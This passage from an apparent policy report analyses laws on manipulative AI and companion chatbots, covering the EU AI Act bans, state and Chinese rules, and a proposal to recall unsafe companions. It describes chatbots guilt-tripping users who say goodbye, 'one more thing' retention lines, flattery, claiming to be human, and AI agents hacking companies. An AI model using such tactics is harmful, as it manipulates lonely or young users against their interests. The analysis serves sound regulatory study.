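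Limits on gambling offers also require nothing of gamblers, who might otherwise have to opt out of each company's messages while trying to stop betting. *Regulatory Whack-a-mole*, a review of marketing restrictions, finds that free bets and similar inducements are the kind of marketing most directly linked to gambling behaviour, and that the strongest evidence on how limits affect behaviour comes from Spain's 2020 restrictions. Australia prohibits sign-up offers, but almost half of the 20 young adults in a study there had used one, probably through offshore companies. Limits on offers therefore work best where regulators can also block unlicensed operators or their payments.

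## Laws against manipulative AI and rules for companion chatbots

Fraud is a crime whatever tools the fraudster uses, but a companion app that makes users feel guilty about leaving may not break any older law. The European Union has banned the most harmful kinds of manipulation by any AI system. US states and China have written rules specifically for companion chatbots. These rules cover fewer products than the EU ban but usually require less proof of harm.

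### What the EU bans

The first two prohibited practices listed in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act concern manipulation. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that a case must meet every element in the table, with a plausible causal link connecting them.

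| Element | Point (a): manipulation | Point (b): exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distorted behaviour | The system aims to distort behaviour materially, or does so, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | The system aims to distort behaviour materially, or does so |
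| Harm | Significant harm, either actual or reasonably likely | The same |

The Commission reads the word "purposefully" broadly, so it can cover a system that learned to manipulate from its training data or from people's ratings, whatever its maker intended. The guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues on this point, and they make an exception for incidental manipulation if the company took suitable precautions. The ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, so an open guilt trip can count.

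Point (b) protects children, older people, disabled people and those in situations such as extreme poverty or heavy debt. Loneliness alone does not qualify someone for this protection, because the Commission regards it as something anyone may experience. Manipulation that exploits loneliness can still fall under point (a).

The distortion must be more than a minor influence, but regulators need only show that the system can cause it, not that it has. They normally assess the effect on an average member of the affected group, or can assess it on a particular person if the manipulation is personalised. Point (b) doesn't require impaired decision-making, because the Commission assumes that the people this point protects are already less able to defend themselves.

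Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The European Commission accepts that psychological harm may build up slowly, but it also requires the effect on each individual to be significant. This requirement fits poorly with public health, because a chatbot that made every user slightly more depressed could cause many extra cases of depression even if hardly any user could show a significant effect.

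### Applying the ban to a guilt-laden goodbye

Suppose a woman tells her companion app most nights that she is going to bed, and it replies that it exists only for her and will be alone. She feels guilty and stays for another hour. After some months she is short of sleep and has stopped seeing her friends.

She has a strong case that the reply uses a manipulative technique, because it exploits guilt. It is arguably also deceptive, because the software will not be lonely. The company might argue that its model learned the line from fiction and that the manipulation was incidental. That defence would be weak if the company had never tested how its chatbot responds to goodbyes, or had tested it and changed nothing.

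Distortion is harder to judge. Her goodbye is unusually good evidence that she would otherwise have left. But the company could reply that she knew the time, knew she was talking to software and could have closed the app, so nothing impaired her ability to make an informed decision. In the farewell experiments, such replies kept people only about 26 seconds longer than a polite goodbye did. Her own chat records would support her case better than this average.

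The claim is most likely to fail on harm. The guidelines' examples of psychological harm include a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and could contribute to suicidal behaviour. They also describe a lawful human-like companion that keeps users engaged but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. To show that her app resembles the first, the woman would need evidence that the replies made her lose sleep and friends, and that she was not already lonely and sleeping badly. The company could also argue that it could not have foreseen the harm if the cause lay in parts of her life it knew nothing about.

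A 14-year-old would have a better chance, because the Commission recommends a precautionary approach to children and considers some harms that adults might tolerate unacceptable for them. But the case might still belong under point (a), because the guidelines limit point (b) to manipulation aimed at a vulnerable group, and this app sends the same replies to everyone.

Either user might find it easier to complain under EU consumer law, which bans misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm.

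### Is the ban too narrow?

The first draft of the EU's AI Act banned only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of age or disability, and it considered only physical and psychological harm. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, cited a meta-analysis in which subliminal stimuli had little effect, which meant the draft would have missed more effective methods of manipulation. Legislators later extended the ban to cover manipulative and deceptive techniques, the exploitation of social and economic vulnerability, and financial harm.

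They did not fully answer the criticism about vulnerability. In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2023) argues that machine learning is dangerous mainly because it can find a particular person's weaknesses, whereas the law treats only certain groups as vulnerable. Someone who spends recklessly when tired belongs to no protected group. Cohen adds that personalised manipulation escapes public scrutiny, because nobody else sees a message written for one user. Many shoppers, by contrast, have learned from the press why shops set prices just below a round number.

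The essay on the OECD's website also called for the Act to recognise harm to people's time and autonomy. Under that standard, the woman's lost hour might be enough. The European Commission defends a narrow reading of the bans on the grounds that they interfere heavily with other people's freedom and carry the highest fines. A law against taking people's time would also be difficult in practice, because it would need to exempt the cliffhangers that television series use to keep people watching.

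The emphasis on harm also permits some hidden influence. The guidelines' examples of lawful systems include a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help users stop smoking. Susser and colleagues would probably object if users didn't know about the techniques, even if their health improved.

### Enforcement and amendments

No regulator appears to have announced a fine for manipulation under either point by early December 2026. Denmark's digital agency completed its first inspections for prohibited AI that September, which covered telemarketing among other sectors (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). The EU's AI Office is reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but over AI agents that hacked other companies, not manipulation (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

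The EU amended the Act in 2026 but seems to have left both manipulation bans unchanged. It added a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

Other laws have led to penalties sooner. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025, partly for inadequate age checks and for processing emotional data without a sufficient legal basis, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026).

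### Companion rules by mechanism

Twelve US states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The table compares the main approaches, including China's.

| Mechanism | Example | Status in early December 2026 |
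|---|---|---|
| Crisis protocols | New York and California | In force |
| Reminders that the chatbot is not human | New York for all users, California mainly for minors | In force |
| Limits on manipulative engagement | Washington, for minors | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Duty of loyalty to the user | North Carolina's Senate Bill 624 | Not enacted |
| Combined rules on dependence, breaks and leaving | China | In force since July 2026 |

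A crisis protocol requires a company to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help. Washington will also require companies to publish how many referrals they made in the previous year. This will give health researchers a figure they now lack, but it will not show how many users called a helpline or what happened to them.

Washington's limits address manipulation most directly. The House's version, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026), lists eight techniques that companies must take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from using with minors. They include excessive praise meant to foster attachment, romantic role-play, encouraging secrecy from parents, and presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going. Another is simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation or delete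 an account.

A case over the guilt-laden goodbye to a 14-year-old would be much simpler in Washington than in the EU, because nobody would have to prove distorted behaviour or significant harm. The fear-of-missing-out message, which kept people longest in the farewell experiments, is less clearly covered. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" expresses no distress, so it would be covered only if a court treated it as a statement designed to discourage breaks or as a technique that prolongs an emotional relationship.

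The larger gap is that Washington's limits apply only if the company knows that the user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors. A company that never checks ages may avoid them, and adults get no such protection. Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and health at Michigan State University, told The State News that adults can also be at higher risk of dependence during transitions such as retirement, when they lose familiar company (*AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand*, 2026).

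California's existing law has weaker limits on manipulative engagement than Washington's or Oregon's, according to law firm Morgan Lewis' comparison, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). This may change. In October 2026, New York enacted wider restrictions on how chatbots behave with children, shortly after California passed similar laws, according to Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026).

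People also disagree about which products these laws should cover. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that Washington's definition could include ordinary business chatbots as they become more conversational. The House text exempts customer service bots unless they sustain a relationship and are likely to elicit emotional responses. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies have sought state rules that exempt some of their key products. A narrow definition could leave out general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, the subject of most of the lawsuits over deaths and delusions described earlier.

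A law that imposed a duty of loyalty would not have to list manipulative techniques. Lawyers and trustees already have to put their clients' interests before their own, and the legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued that companies that hold people's data should have a similar duty. North Carolina's Senate Bill 624, introduced in 2025, would forbid companies to design chatbots in ways that significantly conflict with users' best interests. North Carolina is not among the 12 states that Tobey and colleagues list.

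Such a duty could protect adults and cover future tactics. It could also have applied to the hypothetical AI coach that sent whichever prompt kept people in the app. But the duty is vague, and a court would have to decide what a user's best interests are. A night-shift worker who enjoys talking to a companion chatbot at 3 a.m. may not want a company to decide that these conversations are bad for her.

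### China's rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025, and the final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft combined most of the American mechanisms and applied many of them to adults. It prohibited companies from designing services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. It also required companies to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over the conversation if a user explicitly proposed suicide.

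The draft also required companies offering emotional companionship to provide an easy way to leave, not obstruct users from leaving, and stop promptly when users asked to leave by button or keyword. These requirements would probably cover replies that try to keep users with "one more thing" as well as those that make them feel guilty, because they depend on what the user asked for rather than the emotion in the reply.

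The wider powers have drawbacks. A company has to monitor intimate conversations to detect dependence or a crisis, and users may have good reason to fear who else could read them. The same regulator also controls political speech online.

### Do reminders help?

Rules requiring repeated reminders are among the easiest to write and check. New York requires a reminder at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California requires one every three hours for users the company knows to be minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. Washington will require one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

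In an opinion piece published in March 2026, Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius argue that such reminders may not work and could do harm. According to The State News, they say that most users already know their companion is software, and they find no sign that being told so makes people less attached. Reminders could even strengthen the bond, since people confide in chatbots partly because they believe software will not judge them, and confiding deepens attachment.

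They also worry that reminding users their companion isn't human could cause distress. A lonely person may feel lonelier and get less comfort from the conversation. In the most extreme cases, a user who believes they can join their companion in another reality or after death might become more suicidal. The people most likely to suffer are those who turned to a chatbot because they lacked friends or medical care.

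Reminders that a chatbot is not a person may help users who know this but lose sight of it. Someone absorbed in a long conversation may start to treat the chatbot's affection or praise as a person's, and an interruption gives them a chance to stop. The American Psychological Association encourages regular reminders in its advice on AI. Reminders may also help users who do not know that they are talking to an AI, as was apparently the case with Thongbue Wongbandue.

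His case supports honest disclosure more than repetition. Washington's law separately requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be human, including when a user asks, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Campos-Castillo and Laestadius's objections do not count against such a rule, since a user who asks wants to know.

Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every evening would see New York's notice at the start but never the three-hour reminder. The repeated reminders therefore go mainly to people in very long sessions, who may most need an interruption but may also be the most easily hurt by one.

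The evidence on both sides is indirect. Cheng and colleagues found that telling people advice came from an AI did not make it less persuasive, and AI Watchdog's more successful warnings named specific tactics. A company could settle much of the dispute by randomly assigning adult users to a notice at the start only, hourly reminders that the chatbot isn't human, or hourly suggestions to take a break. It would then measure users' sleep, loneliness and time with other people over several months. Comparing the groups would show whether any benefit comes from the interruption or from the reminder that the chatbot isn't human.

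### Federal law and the Federal Trade Commission

Federal law does not appear to have displaced the state rules. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and called for a national standard, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. The order also said that the national standard should not override state protections for children. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) reported that in June 2026 states were still legislating where Congress had not. State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills that year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

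The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A chatbot that claims to be human could be deceptive. To be unfair, a practice must cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Under the agency's long-standing policy, a small harm to many people can be substantial, which suits public health better than the EU's focus on the individual. But emotional harm alone is usually not enough under that policy, so a chatbot that makes users feel guilty for leaving would be easier to challenge if it also led them to spend money.

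Mills reports that three organisations filed a complaint about Replika with the FTC in January 2025, alleging fake testimonials and manipulative sales tactics. These are the organisations' allegations, not FTC findings. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm, protect children and make money from engagement. The FTC issued these orders under its power to study an industry, so they do not imply that any of the companies broke the law.

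## The proposal to recall companion chatbots as unsafe products

The new American laws on companion chatbots set rules for how the products behave, but they don't require companies to show that a chatbot is safe before selling it. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a Brookings Institution policy brief by Seton Hall University law professor Gaia Bernstein, proposes adding that requirement. It recommends that regulators treat companion chatbots much as they treat drugs and medical devices. New products would need approval before sale, and regulators could recall unsafe ones already on the market.

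### Three layers of harm

Bernstein divides the harm into three layers. One is a lack of guardrails, which allows chatbots to encourage self-harm, have sexual conversations with minors or reinforce delusions. Another is addictive design, such as human voices, invented life stories, flattery and pleas not to leave. She considers adolescents especially susceptible, because the parts of the brain that respond to social rewards develop before those that control impulses.

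The remaining layer is disrupted social development. Teenagers learn to get on with people partly through embarrassment, arguments and rejection, and a companion that always approves gives them no practice in handling these. At the launch event, recorded in Brookings' *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026), Bernstein described a vicious circle in which children who lack this practice become less likely to seek out other people. She thinks adults may lose social skills too.

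Most laws address only the missing guardrails. A company could follow every rule on suicidal users and still sell a 13-year-old an artificial friend that replaces real ones. Bernstein argues that only restrictions on minors' access and a broad duty of loyalty to users would address this problem, though the duty would work more slowly.

### Judging products by their effects

Bernstein wants regulators to decide whether software counts as a medical device by its effect on health instead of its intended purpose, which is the current test. A companion app that made people ill would then need approval even if its maker called it entertainment. Regulators have widened their scope before. In 2013, for example, they began to treat software as a medical device even when it was not part of a machine such as an X-ray scanner.

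SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) describes a World Health Organization workshop in January 2026 where international experts recommended recognising the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern. The recommendation covered all generative AI, including tools not designed for mental health.

Bernstein seems optimistic in writing that her approach does not require expanding the FDA's authority. The federal definition of a medical device refers to intended use, so Congress would probably have to change it or give the job to another agency. A test based on effects would also need a boundary, since television and video games can displace friends too. When ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks in the trial, their loneliness fell slightly, even though most of them used it for work. A regulator acting on evidence of effects might therefore have to examine ordinary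 assistants as well as companions.

### How a recall works

Regulators can order recalls of cars and medical devices, but no American agency has this power over companion chatbots. A car recall usually begins with the manufacturer, which finds a defect through its own tests or customers' reports, tells the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and offers a repair. Recalls of medical devices follow a similar course under the FDA. Regulators rarely need to order a recall, because companies know that refusing can lead to an order.

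Software is easier to recall than physical products in one respect, because users don't have to do anything. Some carmakers now fix defects by sending an update to the car, and a chatbot company could likewise change or disable a harmful feature remotely. OpenAI did something close to this in April 2025, when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it. Under Bernstein's system, a regulator could have ordered the withdrawal if OpenAI had refused, and could have checked the replacement.

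A regulator can act only on harms it hears about, so Bernstein would require companies to report them, along with changes in use such as the hours people spend with a companion. She leaves open whether schools that provide AI tutors should also have to report. She answers the objection that reporting would be burdensome by arguing that companies already collect much of the data for advertising and training.

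A recall doesn't have to be permanent. Bernstein points out that the FDA initially turns down more than a third of drug applications with a list of problems to fix, and that most companies that reapply eventually succeed. But users can become attached to a companion chatbot in a way that drivers seldom are to a faulty car part, and some people have been very distressed when a company changed their companion. Bernstein treats this distress as a reason to act before more people become attached. It is also a reason to give existing users notice and support, unless the danger is immediate.

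### Why companies may not act alone

Bernstein argues that no company can make its companion chatbots safer by itself, because less addictive products lose users to competitors. Suppose two companies each earn $100 million a year from companions that make users feel guilty about leaving. If only one company drops this tactic, it earns $70 million and its rival earns $120 million. If both drop it, each earns $95 million. A company would lose $30 million by acting alone, but only $5 million under a rule that binds both.

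These figures are invented, and the real incentives vary by tactic. A company might gain by dropping messages that annoy users, such as the arm-grabbing message in the farewell experiments. Bernstein's argument therefore applies better to the "one more thing" message. Her claim that no company can act safely alone is probably too strong, but companies have little reason to give up effective tactics that customers don't mind.

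### Are bans for minors really recalls?

A full approval system would take years to build, so Bernstein wants legislators to pass existing bills. The best known is the GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025. According to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), it would ban AI companions for minors and make all chatbots disclose that they are neither human nor qualified professionals. It would also impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves or others. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 22 votes to 0 at the end of April 2026, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. It was still a proposal in August.

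Bernstein argues that bans on companion chatbots for minors are in effect product recalls. They take unsafe products away from minors but don't affect travel planners or customer service bots, and a company can return to the market with a safer design. She doesn't count bills that allow access with parental consent as recalls, because some children would keep their access.

The comparison is only partly right. A recalled car can go back on the road once its maker has fixed the brakes. Under the GUARD Act, a company could offer minors a chatbot again only if it no longer acted as a companion, even if the companion had been shown to help lonely 16-year-olds. A New York bill, S9051, comes closer to a recall because it lists unsafe features that a company could remove, such as emotional appeals and keeping personal information in memory. Congress could make the GUARD Act work like a recall by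 letting companies submit evidence of safety and get permission to sell to minors.

### The argument from loneliness to early death

Much of Bernstein's case that companion chatbots are a public health problem concerns loneliness. She cites the US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory, which links poor social connection to a 26% higher risk of premature death, a 29% higher risk of heart disease and a 32% higher risk of stroke. She also repeats the advisory's comparison of poor social connection to smoking 15 cigarettes a day.

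Those figures come from studies of people who lacked human company or felt lonely, not of people who used chatbots. They support the claim that lasting loneliness is dangerous, though illness can also isolate people. The argument also requires that companion chatbots make people lonelier and that the loneliness lasts.

Suppose that 10 million people use companions, which make 2% of them chronically lonely who would not otherwise have been. Suppose also that 0.5% of people who aren't lonely die in a typical year, and that chronic loneliness raises this risk by 26%. The number of extra deaths each year would be

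10,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.005 × 0.26 = 260.

If companions instead relieved chronic loneliness in 2% of users, the same calculation would give 260 fewer deaths. The mortality figures therefore can't show whether companions cause or prevent deaths overall. That depends on how companions affect loneliness, and the evidence on that is much weaker.

Bernstein cites OpenAI's research to support the claim that heavy, long-term chatbot use increases loneliness. But that link may be a selection effect, and the month-long UK trial, which had no chatbot-free comparison group, found no effect of chatbots' relationship-seeking on users' emotional or social health. Public Citizen, a campaign group that considers companion chatbots a high-risk product, says the evidence that they relieve loneliness is mixed.

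Bernstein also notes that Americans aged 15 to 24 spent about 150 minutes a day with friends in person in 2003 and only 35 in 2024. The Surgeon General's advisory put the figure at about 40 minutes in 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release. The pandemic lowered the 2020 figure, but companion chatbots can hardly have caused most of the decline. They might still make it harder to reverse.

A report from the Virginia Division of Legislative Services (2026) links flattery, human-like design and the prolonging of conversations to emotional risks, but finds little scientific evidence that such features cause emotional harm across whole populations, partly because the technology is new. This gap in the evidence does not show that the features are safe. The case for recalling a chatbot that encourages self-harm does not depend on loneliness, and a regulator could act on it now.

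### The psychologists' warnings and the October conference

In a November 2025 advisory, the American Psychological Association (2025) warned that most chatbots and wellness apps used for mental health are not meant to treat anyone, may lack scientific validation and often lack adequate safety measures. This is mainly a claim about missing evidence, which is easier to support than a claim about how much harm the products do.

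An earlier advisory, from June 2025, dealt with adolescents. As Bernstein summarises it, relationships with AI companions may displace or interfere with real ones, and teenagers with weak social skills may be at particular risk. The concern draws on research into how young people learn from their peers, which makes the harm plausible. Measuring it would require following teenagers who use companions and comparing them with similar teenagers who don't.

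Mitch Prinstein, the association's chief of psychology, told a Senate committee in September 2025 that AI could improve diagnosis and widen access to treatment, but that unregulated chatbots could cause severe psychological harm (Prinstein, 2025). He also said that the technology was shaping young minds "in ways we are only beginning to understand". Bernstein cites this testimony for the claim that companions may relieve loneliness at first and worsen it later. The testimony is an expert's reading of the research, so it shouldn't count as a separate finding.

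Prinstein also supports the AI Psychological Research Coalition, which the psychologist Zak Stein founded. Fairplay, which campaigns to protect children from technology companies, lists itself among the coalition's supporters, along with the Center for Humane Technology and the Human Change Foundation. The coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) announced the results of a meeting of psychologists and civil society leaders at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October 2026.

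SmarterArticles quotes one speaker, Dalia Hashad, as saying that "we are in a public health emergency". Hashad handles state affairs for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks and was a partner in the event. Under US law, the health secretary formally declares public health emergencies, and has not declared one over chatbots. Hashad added that even the companies do not understand the psychological damage their products can cause. If she is right, that is a good reason to make them investigate, but it also means that nobody knows how large the damage is.

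The participants agreed on seven areas that urgently need research, including suicide and other crises, dependence, relationships and child development. These cover most of the harms that Bernstein's proposal is meant to prevent. The coalition describes its literature review as an effort "to bridge research and advocacy". Its judgment that the research is urgent therefore carries less weight than the same judgment from a group with no position on regulation would, though its conclusions may still be right.

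### What a company would have to prove

Before launching a companion chatbot, a company would have to show that the chatbot's guardrails work and that it doesn't encourage excessive use or displace human relationships. Bernstein doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough or how long the tests should last. The table lists ways a company might test each claim.

| Claim | Possible test | Main difficulty |
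|---|---|---|
| The guardrails work | Thousands of simulated conversations, including very long ones, followed by a small monitored release | Serious failures may be too rare to appear |
| It doesn't encourage excessive use | Randomly assign people to the companion or a plainer version for several months, and compare their sleep and hours of use | Nobody has agreed how much use is excessive |
| It doesn't displace relationships | Randomly assign people to the companion or to no companion for a year, and compare loneliness and time with others | Effects on children's social skills may take years to appear |

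If no one in a trial suffers serious harm, the true rate is probably below 3 divided by the number of participants. To show that its companion seriously harms fewer than one user in 10,000, a company would therefore need about 30,000 participants, none of them seriously harmed. The loneliness trial could be smaller. If the companion really had no effect, about 1,240 people in each group would give an 80% chance of ruling out an average worsening of 0.1 standard deviations. The UK trial was about that size, so a large company could afford one, but a small company might not be able to.

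No trial could cover the longest-term harms. Bernstein cites research that links isolation in childhood to a higher risk of heart disease in adulthood, and a regulator can't wait 20 years for results. It would have to accept a substitute, such as time spent with friends after a year, without knowing how well that predicts later health. Testing a companion on children would also mean letting them use it, and an ethics committee would probably want good results in adults first.

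Updates make approval harder. If a company changes its model every month, a year-long trial will end with evidence about a version that the company replaced 11 months earlier. Requiring a new trial for each version would effectively stop the company from updating the product, even to make it safer. The FDA already lets makers of AI medical devices get a planned range of changes approved in advance, and a regulator of companion chatbots could do the same. Routine updates might need only quick checks of how the chatbot responds to goodbyes, false beliefs and suicidal users, while a new model or a new way of earning money would need a longer trial.

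Quick checks will miss some problems, as OpenAI's did with the flattering update. Continuous monitoring and the power to order rapid withdrawals would therefore probably protect users of a fast-changing chatbot better than a single approval. This supports the part of the proposal that Bernstein considers most urgent.

### Objections to bans

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposes banning chatbots for minors. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues that a ban would cut young people off from support available at any hour, while shortages of mental health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans. ITIF prefers parental controls, crisis protocols, lessons in using AI and more research.

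How much support teenagers would lose depends on how a law defines a companion. A narrow definition would still let them ask a general-purpose chatbot about anxiety. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the GUARD Act's language too broad. Bernstein replies that teenagers with weak social skills are the most likely to retreat into companions and the least likely to seek the human contact they need. These teenagers may also have the fewest people to turn to if they lose a companion. A study of the teenagers who lost open-ended chat on Character.AI would be the most relevant evidence for either side.

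ITIF also sees the bans as a repeat of earlier panics over television, video games and social media. It objects to comparisons with tobacco, because every brand of cigarette is harmful but chatbots differ from one another. This is a better argument against banning all companions than against recalls, which would remove particular products after they have been examined.

The think tank makes a weaker argument about flattery. It cites the *Science* study by Cheng and colleagues as proof that users prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad, and concludes that removing sycophancy would remove what attracts many people to chatbots. But the same experiments found that flattery made people less willing to repair their relationships, so users' preference for these models is poor evidence that the models are good for them.

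Social media is a weak precedent for both sides. Bernstein acknowledges that scientists still dispute how much it harms children, but points to warnings from health bodies and to a March 2026 case in which a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting a young user. ITIF replies that research does not show harm on the scale of tobacco. The verdict concerned one user, so it can't settle how much social media harms children in general. Even firm evidence about social media would not establish the effects of companion chatbots, because talking to a chatbot differs greatly from scrolling through other people's posts.

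Age checks also create problems for adults. To exclude minors, a company has to find out who is an adult, and asking for identity documents could link people's names to very intimate conversations. Software can estimate age from a face or from patterns of use, but it makes mistakes. If it classed 5% of 10 million adult users as minors, 500,000 people would have to prove their age another way. ITIF proposes instead that parents mark a child's device, which would then signal to apps that the user is a minor. This would protect privacy better, but it wouldn't help children whose parents never set it up.

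In her brief, Bernstein responds more fully to the objection that children will evade age checks. She would require companies to exclude minors by default, and accepts that some would still get in. To deal with companies based abroad, she suggests making Apple and Google remove unsafe apps from their American stores, or restricting payments, as the United States has done with online gambling. Neither measure would stop a determined teenager from using a website, but both would make companion chatbots harder to find and pay for.

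The remaining objection is that the US Constitution protects speech, which includes conversation. ITIF warns that bans would keep lawful speech from minors and from adults who can't or won't prove their age. Bernstein replies that courts have so far declined to treat companions' output as protected speech, and that regulators would be controlling a product's design, not the opinions it expresses. But the ruling in Garcia's case came at an early stage, and the parties settled, so no higher court will review it.

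Her distinction also works better for some features than for others. A court might well treat a ban on flattery or guilt as a restriction on speech, because it concerns what the chatbot tells the user, whereas a limit on memory or notifications concerns how the software operates. Legislators who want a law to survive a challenge could start with features that a company can switch off without changing what the chatbot is allowed to say.
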